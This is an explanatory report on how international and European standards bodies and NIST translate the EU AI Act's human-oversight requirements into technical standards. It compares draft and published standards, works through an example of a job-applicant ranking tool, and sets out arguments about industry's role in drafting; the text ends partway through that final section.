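# How technical standards bodies shape human-oversight requirements for AI

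## How a legal duty becomes a technical standard

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct, override or stop an AI system while it is in use. The best-known law requiring it is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The duty applies to high-risk AI systems, which are those in categories such as recruitment or credit scoring for which the Act sets binding requirements. The Act specifies what oversight must achieve, but not how a warning should look on a screen, how fast a stop function must act, or how to test whether an operator understands the system. Technical standards, written by committees little known outside engineering, are supposed to supply that detail.

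The most important of those committees here are SC 42, which works worldwide, and JTC 21, which works for Europe. The engineers' association IEEE writes its own AI standards, and the US agency NIST publishes voluntary guidance that serves a similar purpose.

### What a standard is

*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012*, which governs standard-setting in the European Union, defines a standard as a technical specification for repeated use that a recognised standards body has adopted and that nobody is obliged to follow. A company may therefore ignore a standard, which a private body adopts, but it must obey any law that applies to it.

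Guidelines and codes of practice are voluntary too. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes guidelines to explain how it interprets the law. Codes of practice under the AI Act are compliance tools for matters that current standards do not cover, chiefly general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. In its published answers to common questions, the Commission describes codes and standards as similar in purpose, but with one legal benefit that only harmonised standards can bring. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's formal request to support a law. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliamentary Research Service keeps up to date. The oversight standards now being prepared therefore cover only high-risk systems.

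Standards follow strict wording conventions. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. If a clause provides that an operator "should" be able to override an output, a company can omit the override and still claim to follow the standard, which it could not do if the clause used "shall". Drafters also label each clause as normative, meaning it counts towards compliance, or informative, meaning it only explains.

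Some documents from standards bodies are entirely informative. JTC 21 is preparing a technical report that will give an overview of the AI Act standards, and StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes the report as containing neither requirements nor guidance. So knowing that a standards body has published something on oversight is of little use without knowing what type of document it is.

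### The four bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva, share a committee for information technology, JTC 1. Its subcommittee on AI, SC 42, dates from 2017. SC 42's members are national standards bodies, one for each country, and companies cannot join. The members include DIN for Germany, AFNOR for France, and the American National Standards Institute for the United States, which also runs the subcommittee's secretariat. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. National members' dues and the sale of standards fund ISO, while the experts who work on the standards are usually paid by their employers. SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard,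 which covers how an organisation runs its processes rather than the properties a product must have.

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, also work through national delegations, from 34 European countries, some of them outside the EU. They set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 and gave its secretariat to the Danish standards body. A third European organisation, ETSI, covers telecommunications and has only an advisory role in the AI Act standards.

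A firm that wants to influence JTC 21's work joins the relevant committee of its national standards body, typically for a fee (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2023). That committee can appoint the firm's employee as a drafting expert. CEN and CENELEC do not pay these experts for their time or, by default, reimburse their travel. Employers and committee fees cover most of the cost of the work, and sales of the finished standards provide further funding.

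The European Commission gives CEN and CENELEC grants for particular standards. It also finances four organisations that represent small firms (SBS), consumers (ANEC), the environment (ECOS) and workers (ETUC). In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said the four organisations receive between €366,000 a year (ETUC) and €1.65 million a year (SBS). Those sums cover all their standards work, of which AI is a small part.

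IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association based in the United States, with no national delegations. Depending on the project, participants are either individuals representing themselves or companies and other organisations, with one vote each. A draft needs returned ballots from at least 75 per cent of the voting group, and approval from 75 per cent of those who vote for or against. Dues, fees and sales fund the work. IEEE has concentrated on ethics in design. Its 2021 standard, IEEE 7000, sets out a process for engineers to identify the values of the people a system will affect and turn those values into requirements.

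The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US Department of Commerce agency funded by Congress. It has no members, and nobody outside the agency votes on what it publishes. In a 2020 law, Congress ordered NIST to develop the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST requested information, held workshops, published two full drafts for comment and released the final version in January 2023. The framework is free and voluntary. It does not meet the EU's definition of a standard because a government agency issued it on its own authority, but many companies use it as one.

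These rules determine where disagreements are argued. If two German companies disagree about how much of a system's workings an operator must be able to see, they have to settle it in the German committee, which then presents a single position at the European level. In an IEEE project run on company membership, each company would cast its own vote. At NIST, both would submit comments, and the agency's staff would decide.

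### The European method since 1985

European legislation once specified technical details product by product, and governments took years to agree on each text. In 1985 the European Community adopted the New Approach, under which legislation would contain only essential requirements, meaning the results a product must achieve, and European standards would describe ways to achieve them. The AI Act follows this pattern, although AI has little in common with the toys and machines for which the pattern was designed.

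Pouget and colleagues use the Act's rule on risk management to illustrate the gap that a standard has to fill. The risk that remains after all precautions must be "acceptable", but the Act leaves open to whom. A standard could specify this, name the people who should make the judgement, list the hazards they must consider and describe techniques for estimating the remaining risk. Food safety experts can go further and set a numerical limit, such as a maximum lead content in parts per million. Pouget and colleagues doubt that AI experts will manage to set such limits, because AI systems are too varied and experience with them is too short.

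Bisconti and Galisai reach much the same view from the engineering side. A general standard can require that a system have oversight functions, for example an interface through which operators inspect the main decision variables, override an output and record their decisions. It cannot set a single tolerable error rate for both content moderation and medical diagnosis. They would leave such thresholds to sector-specific standards. If they are right, a general oversight standard will mostly prescribe functions and procedures, and someone will still have to judge whether these suffice in a given hospital or bank.

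When a provider (the company that develops a system and places it on the market) follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. This is called a presumption of conformity.

### One standard, step by step

**The request.** The Commission consults the standards bodies, the stakeholder organisations and the member states, and then adopts a standardisation request. It made its first for the AI Act in May 2023, before the Act was final. The one now in force is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which adjusted the task to the final law and set a new deadline, since missed. It covers ten subjects:

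1. risk management
2. governance and quality of datasets
3. record keeping through logs
4. transparency and information for users
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management in the provider's organisation, including monitoring after a system is on the market
10. conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the rules

All ten standards must include, where applicable, test methods and criteria that an outsider can verify objectively. They must also reflect the state of the art, which the request defines as accepted good practice and which need not include experimental research. Each standard must have an annex, called Annex Z, that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act and lists anything the standard does not cover.

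The request gives the drafters of the human-oversight standard hardly any instruction beyond the words of the law. It only calls for specifications that cover every element of Article 14, the Act's oversight provision. The section on accuracy, by contrast, defines the term, distinguishes it from statistical accuracy and calls for metrics suited to particular kinds of system. The request announces special requirements on sector-specific rules for both subjects, but only the accuracy section contains any.

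CEN and CENELEC have one month to accept or refuse. Since a 2022 amendment, only representatives of the national standards bodies may make that decision, start the necessary projects, or adopt the finished standards.

JTC 21 proposes a project by simple majority, with one vote per country, and the technical boards of both CEN and CENELEC must approve it. A working group of experts then drafts the text. National bodies nominate the experts, whose code of conduct requires them to work for the common European benefit even when their employer would prefer something else. The group decides by consensus, which CEN's member guide *Enquiry/Formal Vote* distinguishes from unanimity. There is consensus when no important interest maintains its opposition on a point of substance and the group has tried to reconcile conflicting arguments.

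Commission officials attend JTC 21 as observers and do not draft the standards. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, seven officials had registered, five of them from the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit. Their task is to explain the law and catch problems early.

Each national body keeps a mirror committee that shadows the European one. In Germany, DIN's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* assigns the planned technical report to a joint AI committee of DIN and the electrotechnical body DKE. Companies, authorities, academics and civil society groups meet there to agree on their country's position. The national body, rather than these participants, votes at European level, and CEN expects its vote to reflect the balance of opinion at home. If a country has no agreed view or lacks expertise, its body should abstain.

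**Public enquiry.** Once the working group has a complete draft, the national bodies open it to comment from anyone with an interest. Each body then submits its country's comments with a vote to approve, disapprove or abstain. The comments often contradict each other. The experts may look for a compromise, or reject a comment and risk losing that country's vote later. Pouget and colleagues note that they can also delete the disputed passage. The standard then passes more easily but covers less of what the Commission requested. This is a real possibility for a subject as contested as oversight, and a reader would have to consult Annex Z to notice the omission.

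In the formal vote, the national bodies vote again, this time on the final draft. Its technical content can no longer change, so any technical comments must wait for the next revision. Under certain conditions CEN skips this vote, so it advises members to approve a draft at the enquiry only if they would accept it as it stands. Countries' votes are weighted by population.

For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN's *Voting policy* provides for one count of all members and another of "Blue-type Members", in practice the national bodies that EU law entitles to decide. British and Turkish bodies also belong to CEN, and the second count ensures that their votes cannot get such a standard adopted against the wishes of the Blue-type Members. If the two results differ, the committee and then the technical board try to reach agreement. If both fail, the Blue-type Members decide.

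**Publication and assessment.** CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. Every member must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflicts with it, as Small Business Standards' *How are standards drafted* notes. The Commission then checks whether the text does what the request and the Act require. It can hire outside consultants for this, but for the AI Act it has chosen to rely on its own staff. In February 2025, about a dozen officials practised by assessing all the drafts that then existed. They criticised the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and the way the standards fitted together.

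The officials work from a checklist that CEN, CENELEC and the Commission agreed for the consultants. One criterion is that requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of a company. This may do little harm for cybersecurity, but oversight depends heavily on who carries it out, how well that person knows the system and how much time they have. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, controls many of those conditions. A product standard can affect them only indirectly, through the functions and instructions that the provider supplies.

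If the assessment is favourable, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard its legal effect. Member states and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. CEN and CENELEC published the first of the requested standards, on quality management, in October 2026, when the one on human oversight was still in development.

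### From an ISO/IEC text to a European one

Much of what JTC 21 has issued so far was first developed by other bodies. Its remit includes considering SC 42's work for adoption, and the 24 documents that iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* attributes to it include ISO/IEC's vocabulary of AI terms and its framework for describing machine-learning systems. The people involved also overlap. In Luxembourg, a single national committee follows both committees, according to ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the country's standards body.

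The legal basis is two cooperation agreements, the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO and the Frankfurt Agreement between CENELEC and IEC. They allow a European committee to adopt a published international standard in full, refer to parts of it, or develop a new text in parallel with the international committee so that both vote on the same draft. CEN lets joint committees such as JTC 21 start adopting a JTC 1 document, or join a new JTC 1 project, after an eight-week consultation of their members, without separate approval from the two technical boards. When ISO and IEC later revise an adopted text, the European revision starts automatically unless the boards grant an exemption.

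World trade rules favour basing standards on international ones, because countries could otherwise use their own standards to keep out foreign goods. For the AI Act, though, the Commission's standardisation request allows a harmonised standard to build on an ISO or IEC text only if that text is compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations, and with EU values.

The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve as the quality management standard under the AI Act and found the two too far apart, especially in how they define risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation manages in light of its own objectives. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it covers harm to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could therefore manage risks to its own objectives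 very well while neglecting risks to other people.

JTC 21 therefore wrote its own quality management standard. It had already declined to develop two key AI Act standards jointly with ISO/IEC, as ETUC (2024) reported in the committee's newsletter. An international standard on human oversight faces the same problem. JTC 21 can adopt it as a European standard under the ordinary rules, but adoption alone gives it no standing under the Act.

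IEEE and NIST have no such standing arrangement with JTC 21. ISO can adopt an IEEE standard, as it did with IEEE 7000 when the two organisations reissued it jointly in 2022, and European bodies could then in principle adopt it like any other JTC 1 text. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that may open a more direct route. It would replace the 2012 regulation and permit wider use of specifications from outside the European system, and it would let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Adach (2026) welcomed the plan in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open-source software. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to examine the proposal.

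## What the standards and drafts say about human oversight

The Commission's request adds little to the AI Act, so the drafters of the European oversight standard have to work from the Act's text. Article 14 sets duties for the provider of an AI system, and Article 26 sets duties for the organization that uses it, such as an employer, hospital or bank. Both articles rely on words such as "effectively" and "necessary", which someone has to turn into features that engineers can build and inspectors can check.

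### Article 14: what the provider must make possible

The opening paragraph of Article 14, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, requires high-risk systems to have "appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the measures must be "commensurate" with those risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

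The article then lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do. Each item contains a word or phrase whose meaning the Act does not settle.

| What overseers must be able to do | Words left open | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do | "properly", "relevant" | Which limits they must know, and in how much detail |
| Monitor its operation and deal with anomalies | "duly" | How often to look, and what counts as an anomaly |
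| Stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | "remain aware" | What would show that a person is aware |
| Interpret the output | "correctly" | Which reading of a score is the correct one |
| Decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | "in any particular situation" | Whether this must be possible before the output takes effect |
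| Intervene in the system or stop it | "safe state" | What a safe state is for software that only scores or sorts |

The whole list applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider may argue that a simple system needs less of it.

The most important word is "effectively", which can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, oversight is effective when the person has the right information and working controls. On a broader reading, it is effective only if the person actually catches a useful share of the errors, which makes compliance an empirical question. The Act does not specify which reading applies, though much of its wording fits the narrow one better. Providers must enable oversight, but nothing in the article requires them to show that it succeeds. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a piece in a Polish legal publication, notes that the Act does not even expressly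 require a system that refuses to run without supervision. The item on automation bias is weaker still, because a person can be aware of the tendency and still give in to it.

The Act's preamble also mentions constraints that the system cannot override and mechanisms that help overseers decide whether, when and how to intervene. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, presents the constraints as mandatory for every provider. But the preamble calls for them only "where appropriate", and In Principle infers that lawmakers did not mean to impose them on everyone. In Principle's reading is more faithful to the text, and a preamble does not create duties of its own in any case.

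Only remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd, have a precise rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where double verification is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Elsewhere the Act does not prescribe how closely a person must be involved. It draws on the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, which described three models of oversight. With a "human in the loop", the process cannot finish without a person's active decision. A "human on the loop" monitors an automated process as it runs. A "human in command" decides whether and when to use the system, without following individual cases. *In Principle* finds that the Act expressly imposes the first model only for biometric identification. A bank and its supplier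 could therefore defend quite different oversight arrangements for a credit-scoring system.

### Article 26: what the deployer must do

Deployers must take "appropriate" measures to ensure they use a system according to the provider's instructions. They must assign oversight to people with the "necessary" competence, training, authority and support. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

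None of these provisions explicitly requires a deployer to have someone oversee the system. *In Principle* treats this gap as significant. Read literally, Article 26 specifies who should perform oversight if the deployer chooses to have any. It also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. The double check for biometric systems could be read as the only case in which the Act makes human involvement compulsory.

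*In Principle* nonetheless rejects that conclusion. The instructions for use must describe the oversight measures, and deployers must follow the instructions, so they must also apply the measures. Some deployers must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights and describe in that assessment how they implement oversight, which would make little sense if oversight were optional.

This seems right, but it makes the deployer's duty depend on instructions that the provider writes. If those instructions contain only one vague sentence on oversight, the deployer has little to follow. A standard for providers can therefore have a considerable effect on what happens in an employer's personnel office, even if the employer never reads it.

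### The European draft, prEN 18229-3

JTC 21's draft on human oversight has changed its number, so public sources list it under different ones. The committee first put logging, transparency and human oversight into a single text, prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Serbia's standards institute listed this version in ISS (2025), with a comment period that had closed in November 2024. In March 2026, ISS (2026) listed a separate Part 3, which still combined transparency with oversight. JTC 21 then divided the material again. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of Part 1 that went to public enquiry in May, covers only logging. By July, ILNAS listed transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3.

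The current draft is prEN 18229-3. The British edition, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), appeared on 30 July 2026 and the German one on 7 August. The German enquiry ran until 7 October, according to DIN. The clauses may still change in response to the comments.

National authorities have had to improvise guidance until the harmonised standards arrive. Spain's AI supervisor, for example, published an interim guideline with practical recommendations on human oversight (AESIA, 2025). It refers to the old combined draft and will need revision.

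StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the scope of prEN 18229-3 as "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for human oversight of AI systems". The draft is meant mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. DIN sells the draft from €105.20 but publishes the contents list free in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The list shows what the clauses are about but not whether they use "shall" or "should", so the following account covers the draft's subjects and not how strict its rules are.

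The main clause begins with risk management. It has headings for identifying risk scenarios, for a "reaction timeframe" and for selecting and documenting measures. The provider probably has to work out how quickly a person must respond in each scenario, since a single time limit could hardly suit both a surgical robot and a loan application. Other headings cover cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, overload and conflict, and reviewing who has been given oversight tasks.

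The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories:

- retrospective review
- intervention triggered by an alert
- continuous monitoring

These categories do not match the three models in the ethics guidelines. In particular, none has a name that clearly means approving each output before it takes effect. "Retrospective" review might include checking a recommendation before anyone acts on it, or it might mean an audit months after, for example, a loan application was rejected.

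One part of the draft covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. It includes the conditions for doing this, the documentation, notifications that the deployer implements, and "limitations on residual risk". The last phrase suggests a check on providers who leave a serious hazard in the product and write in the manual that users must watch out for it. The heading alone does not show how strict that check is.

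The draft has one heading for awareness of automation bias and another for testing. Testing goes further than Article 14, which mentions only awareness. Both headings are on the same page as the start of the material on interpreting outputs, so the instructions for such a test cannot be long. The rules for biometric identification, by comparison, span three pages. They cover technical measures to prevent the release of unreviewed matches, the independence and competence of reviewers, and the review interface and its documentation.

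The draft then covers the functions through which a person intervenes: disregard, override, reverse and transition to a safe state. These closely follow the Act's list, but deciding not to use the system at all has no separate heading, perhaps because it doesn't require a built-in control. The draft ends with what the provider must include in the instructions for use and the technical documentation, followed by an annex that matches its clauses to the Act.

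The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, set out its expectations in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024). It accepted that no standard could prescribe oversight measures for every system, but it expected clear requirements on how to select, implement and test them. It also expected criteria for judging, with human participants where necessary, whether the measures prevent or reduce risk. The headings cover selection and implementation well. Testing appears in only one heading, on automation bias, although other clauses may also contain tests.

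*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are cheap but may not show whether oversight works, with experiments on real overseers, which are more informative but expensive and specific to one context. For example, an inspector can quickly confirm that an override button exists, but it takes a study to find out whether tired staff would press it at the right moment.

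Following prEN 18229-3 alone would not be enough, because oversight also depends on its companion drafts. For example, an overseer cannot review last month's decisions if the system did not log them. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a biometric system's logs should even identify the people who verified each match. The European quality management standard also addresses oversight measures, alongside risk management and data quality, according to CEN/CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

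### The ISO/IEC documents

SC 42 began work on an international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, in August 2023, before JTC 21 had a separate draft. A first ballot, on a committee draft, opened in December 2024. The present draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), went to a twelve-week ballot on 24 November 2025. It was still under development in July 2026, according to ILNAS, and there is no public record of its publication since.

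The draft defines human oversight as "human control and monitoring of AI systems" and offers guidance on it. It applies to organisations of every type and to the whole life of a system, so a deployer can use it directly, whereas the European draft mainly concerns providers. The JRC explains that a document containing only guidance and recommendations, as this one does, cannot give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The draft could still help a company decide how to carry out a requirement from the European standard.

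ISO/IEC 42105 extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, which SC 42 published in April 2024. TS 8200 is a technical specification (TS), a type of document that ISO uses when a subject is not yet ready for a full standard. It is mainly guidance, but it also has a clause of requirements and another on verification and validation.

It describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight. A system is controllable if it presents its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and if it accepts and carries out the controller's instructions to move into another state. A "control point" is any part of the interface where someone can apply control, such as a switch or a software function. When a person takes over from the system, the handover takes time and other resources, which designers should estimate, and they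 should reduce uncertainty on both sides. They should also consider that a change of state may have irreversible side effects.

This vocabulary is useful for describing the stop function in Article 14, which the Act covers in a single line. It also makes controllability testable, because engineers can list a system's states, send an instruction and check whether the system reaches the intended state within the time allowed. ISO/IEC concedes that the list will never be complete for deep learning, because nobody can determine all of a model's possible outputs in advance.

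TS 8200 and the AI Act differ on who may oversee an AI system. Under TS 8200, the controller may be "an authorized human or another external agent", so a second computer program would qualify, whereas Article 14 of the Act requires natural persons. *In Principle* accepts that machines may help an overseer, for instance by filtering information, but holds that they cannot replace a human who understands what the system is doing. A company that put one AI system in charge of another could fully comply with TS 8200 and still have no human oversight in the Act's sense.

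The other difficulty is TS 8200's concept of a safe state, which it defines as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or a loss of control. Its example is a credit system that blocks a loan because it has wrongly predicted that the applicant will not repay. The system has failed to work as specified, but under the document's definition this does not mean it has entered an unsafe state. The distinction makes sense for an engineer working on a robot arm, but the loan applicant is harmed by the mistaken refusal itself, which a stop button would not undo.

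ISO/IEC 42001, *Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), treats human oversight as part of how an organisation manages AI. It requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority, and the organisation to assess risks and the consequences of its AI systems for individuals and societies. The organisation then chooses controls, meaning measures that change a risk, and compares its choice with a reference list in Annex A. Annex B gives guidance on putting the controls into practice. It suggests that organisations decide at which stages they need human oversight, which could include reviewers who check outputs and have authority to override them.

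Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing, for example because its risk assessment found the control unnecessary and no external rule requires it. The strength of oversight under the standard therefore depends heavily on local law in practice. An EU deployer of a high-risk system could hardly justify having no oversight, while a company in a country without such a law might be able to do so in a paragraph. Europe adopted the text as a European standard in March 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2026), but the Commission had already judged it unsuitable as the AI Act's quality management standard.

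SC 42 has also registered a project on human-machine teaming, which is at an early stage. ISO/IEC describes it as requirements and guidance for organisations that deploy AI systems. If it keeps that scope, it would come closer than ISO/IEC 42105 to giving deployers requirements they could be checked against.

### NIST and IEEE

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework treats human oversight as one of many outcomes an organisation should achieve. The central item, MAP 3.5, is a single sentence stating that the organisation defines, assesses and documents its human-oversight processes in line with its own policies. Unified Compliance, a database of compliance rules, reproduces it. Other items cover the division of roles between people and AI systems, the proficiency of operators, and mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use.

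An auditor could check whether such a process is documented. The framework does not specify how good the process must be, only that it follow the organisation's own policy, so a company with an undemanding policy can comply easily. This is reasonable for a voluntary framework covering every industry, but it would be a poor way to enforce a legal duty.

Early in 2026, NIST began separate work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It requested information on how to secure them and announced an initiative on agent standards. An agent may take hundreds of steps between human checks, an oversight problem that MAP 3.5 barely addresses.

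No standard in IEEE's 7000 series is devoted to human oversight, but three are relevant to it. IEEE 7000, the standard on values in design, could lead a design team to include an override because the people affected want one, but it does not require an override. IEEE 7001, from 2021, sets levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators, and defines them so that an assessor can determine which level a system reaches. For users, the levels rise from written information to explanations on request, and eventually to continuous explanation. IEEE 7009, from 2024, covers fail-safe design, which is relevant to stopping a system safely.

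IEEE 7001 deserves more attention than it gets in the European debate. "Correctly interpret" is among the vaguest phrases in Article 14, and a buyer could at least write the standard's graded scale of explanation into a contract. However, the scale measures the explanation a system offers, not how well the user understands it.

### The documents compared

| Document | Requirement or guidance | Addressed to | Product or organisation | Testable? |
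|---|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-3 (draft) | Both | Mainly providers | Product, with measures for deployers | Partly: functions can be checked, and one clause concerns tests for automation bias |
| ISO/IEC 42105 (draft) | Guidance | Any organisation | Both, over the system's life | Not as a pass-or-fail rule |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Mainly guidance, some requirements | Any organisation developing or using AI | Product | Yes, for technical control |
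| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements, with guidance | Any organisation providing or using AI | Organisation | Yes, by audit of processes |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary outcomes | Any organisation | Organisation | Only against its own policies |
| IEEE 7000 | Requirements for a process | Engineering teams | Design process | Yes, for the process |
| IEEE 7001 | Requirements by level | Designers of autonomous systems | Product | Yes, for the transparency offered |

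The documents that are easiest to test compliance with cover machinery or paperwork. None of them sets a general pass mark for how well the person and the system perform together, such as the share of wrong outputs an overseer should catch.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads job applications, gives each one a score from 0 to 100 and sorts them. An employer receives 400 applications for one post. A recruiter looks at the ranking and invites the top 20 to interview. The tool is a high-risk system under the AI Act because it evaluates job candidates.

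Under the Act itself, the provider must explain where the tool is weak, perhaps with applicants who have career breaks or foreign qualifications. The recruiter must be able to tell whether the difference between scores of 81 and 79 means anything, and be able to move an applicant up the list or ignore the list. The employer must choose a recruiter with the training and authority to do this, and provide the necessary support, which ought to include time.

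Even with all this in place, a strong applicant ranked 180th will go unnoticed, because the recruiter has an override function but no reason to open that file. The Act leaves it to the standard to settle questions such as whether "effective" oversight includes looking below the top 20.

**prEN 18229-3** gives the provider a structure for answering it. The provider would treat the wrongful rejection of the applicant as a risk scenario and set a deadline for someone to react, ideally before the rejection letters go out. It could then choose a measure from the draft's categories. A retrospective review might mean reading a random sample of low-ranked applications. An alert might warn the recruiter if applicants over fifty suddenly score much lower than before. Continuous monitoring would mean somebody follows the ranking as applications arrive, which is probably excessive for a single vacancy.

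The heading on overload is also relevant, because one recruiter cannot read 400 applications carefully in an afternoon. To test for automation bias, the provider might insert plainly wrong rankings and see whether recruiters correct them. If the provider leaves the sampling to the employer, it must document this in the instructions, which Article 26 then requires the employer to follow. The draft may require only some of these steps, and it is unlikely to specify a sample size because it applies to every sector.

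**TS 8200** would have the provider define the tool's states, for example "ranking", "paused" and "manual", and the control points the recruiter uses to switch between them. Engineers would test that "pause" stops the ranking and that a paused tool sends no rejections. They would also have to consider letters already sent, because pausing the tool does not recall them. These measures would not help the applicant ranked 180th, because the tool was fully under control throughout.

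**ISO/IEC 42105** would contain advice for both companies, and the employer could use it to design the recruiter's job even if the provider's instructions lacked detail. Either company could choose another approach without breaking a rule.

If the employer wanted a certificate for its management system under **ISO/IEC 42001**, it would name someone responsible for the tool, assess the consequences for applicants, decide which controls it needs and record the decision. An auditor would examine whether the employer had done these things. The employer could hold a certificate whether its recruiter read every tenth rejected application or none, provided that its risk assessment supported the choice and the law allowed it.

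NIST's framework would lead the employer to write down how it oversees the tool and to compare practice with policy. The employer would also need a way to take the tool out of service if, for example, its scores were no longer related to later job performance. An American employer not covered by the AI Act might do only this, or nothing at all.

**The IEEE standards** would mostly affect the provider. Its engineers would use IEEE 7000 to identify what both applicants and recruiters value, and might discover that applicants care whether a person reads their application at all. The provider could also aim for a level of transparency under IEEE 7001 that lets the recruiter ask why the tool ranked one applicant above another. That would help with the 20 applications on the recruiter's desk, but it would help with the remaining 380 only if somebody decided to ask about them.

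## The main views on standards bodies as makers of oversight rules

The AI Act does not specify how many of the other 380 applications a recruiter should look at. Under the EU's method, the experts of JTC 21 decide this, and CEN and CENELEC do not publish their names. Commentators disagree about whether this arrangement is sensible, illegitimate, misconceived or less important than it looks. Most of them write about AI standards in general, or about bias and accuracy, so applying their arguments to human oversight often takes a further step of reasoning.

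### Delegation is necessary, and the Commission supervises it

In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said it was reasonable for industry to have a central role in drafting harmonised standards. It argued that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes specialists who know how companies build AI systems, and that companies are the main users of the standards.

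The complainant, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, wanted standards committees to follow rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission on policy, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that the same rule would exclude anyone employed by a provider of AI systems from JTC 21, and that the committee would lose expertise it needs. This is a serious point, because the person who knows most about how nurses respond to alarms from a diagnostic system may well work for the company that sells it.

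The other half of the argument is that the Commission supervises the work through the request, the observers in JTC 21 and the final review. CEN and CENELEC must also report every six months on how they have helped small firms and civil society to take part. The reviewers' checklist includes wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce. If a standard fails the review, the Commission will reconsider whether to write common specifications, which are technical rules it may adopt itself when suitable harmonised standards are missing. The Commission accepts that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard respects the law.

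CEN and CENELEC attached their own statement to the Commission's reply. In it, they point to the public enquiry and say they have told the public more about their AI work than usual. Their examples include a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers.

Bisconti and Galisai give a practical reason for delegation that does not depend on trust in the Commission. Without standards, every provider would have to devise its own way to prove that its measures were adequate, and every assessor would have to judge evidence that was hard to compare.

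Mueller and Yoo (2026) offer a more general defence in *Taking Standards Seriously*. They call voluntary consensus standards, developed in open processes with many kinds of participants, the most promising "second-best" approach where practical constraints put the ideal out of reach. If they are right, a critic would have to name a better arrangement that governments could put in place, as well as show that the process has flaws.

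The Commission's case gained some support on 25 November 2026, when the Ombudsman closed the inquiry with a finding of no maladministration. The Ombudsman judged that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of the finished standards was meaningful, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). But the inquiry concerned how the Commission does its job, and the Ombudsman was not asked whether the EU should delegate such rules at all. The review process also had a very short record, since the Commission had announced its first Official Journal reference to an AI Act standard, on quality management, only on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

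### Large firms are writing their own rules

The complaint followed Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation *Bias baked in*, which drew on online research and interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards. The group describes the system as private rule-making with legal effect, in which companies that gain from weak rules help write them behind closed doors. By its count, more than half of the JTC 21 members it could identify represented companies or consultancies. It focuses mainly on how large firms turn their presence into influence.

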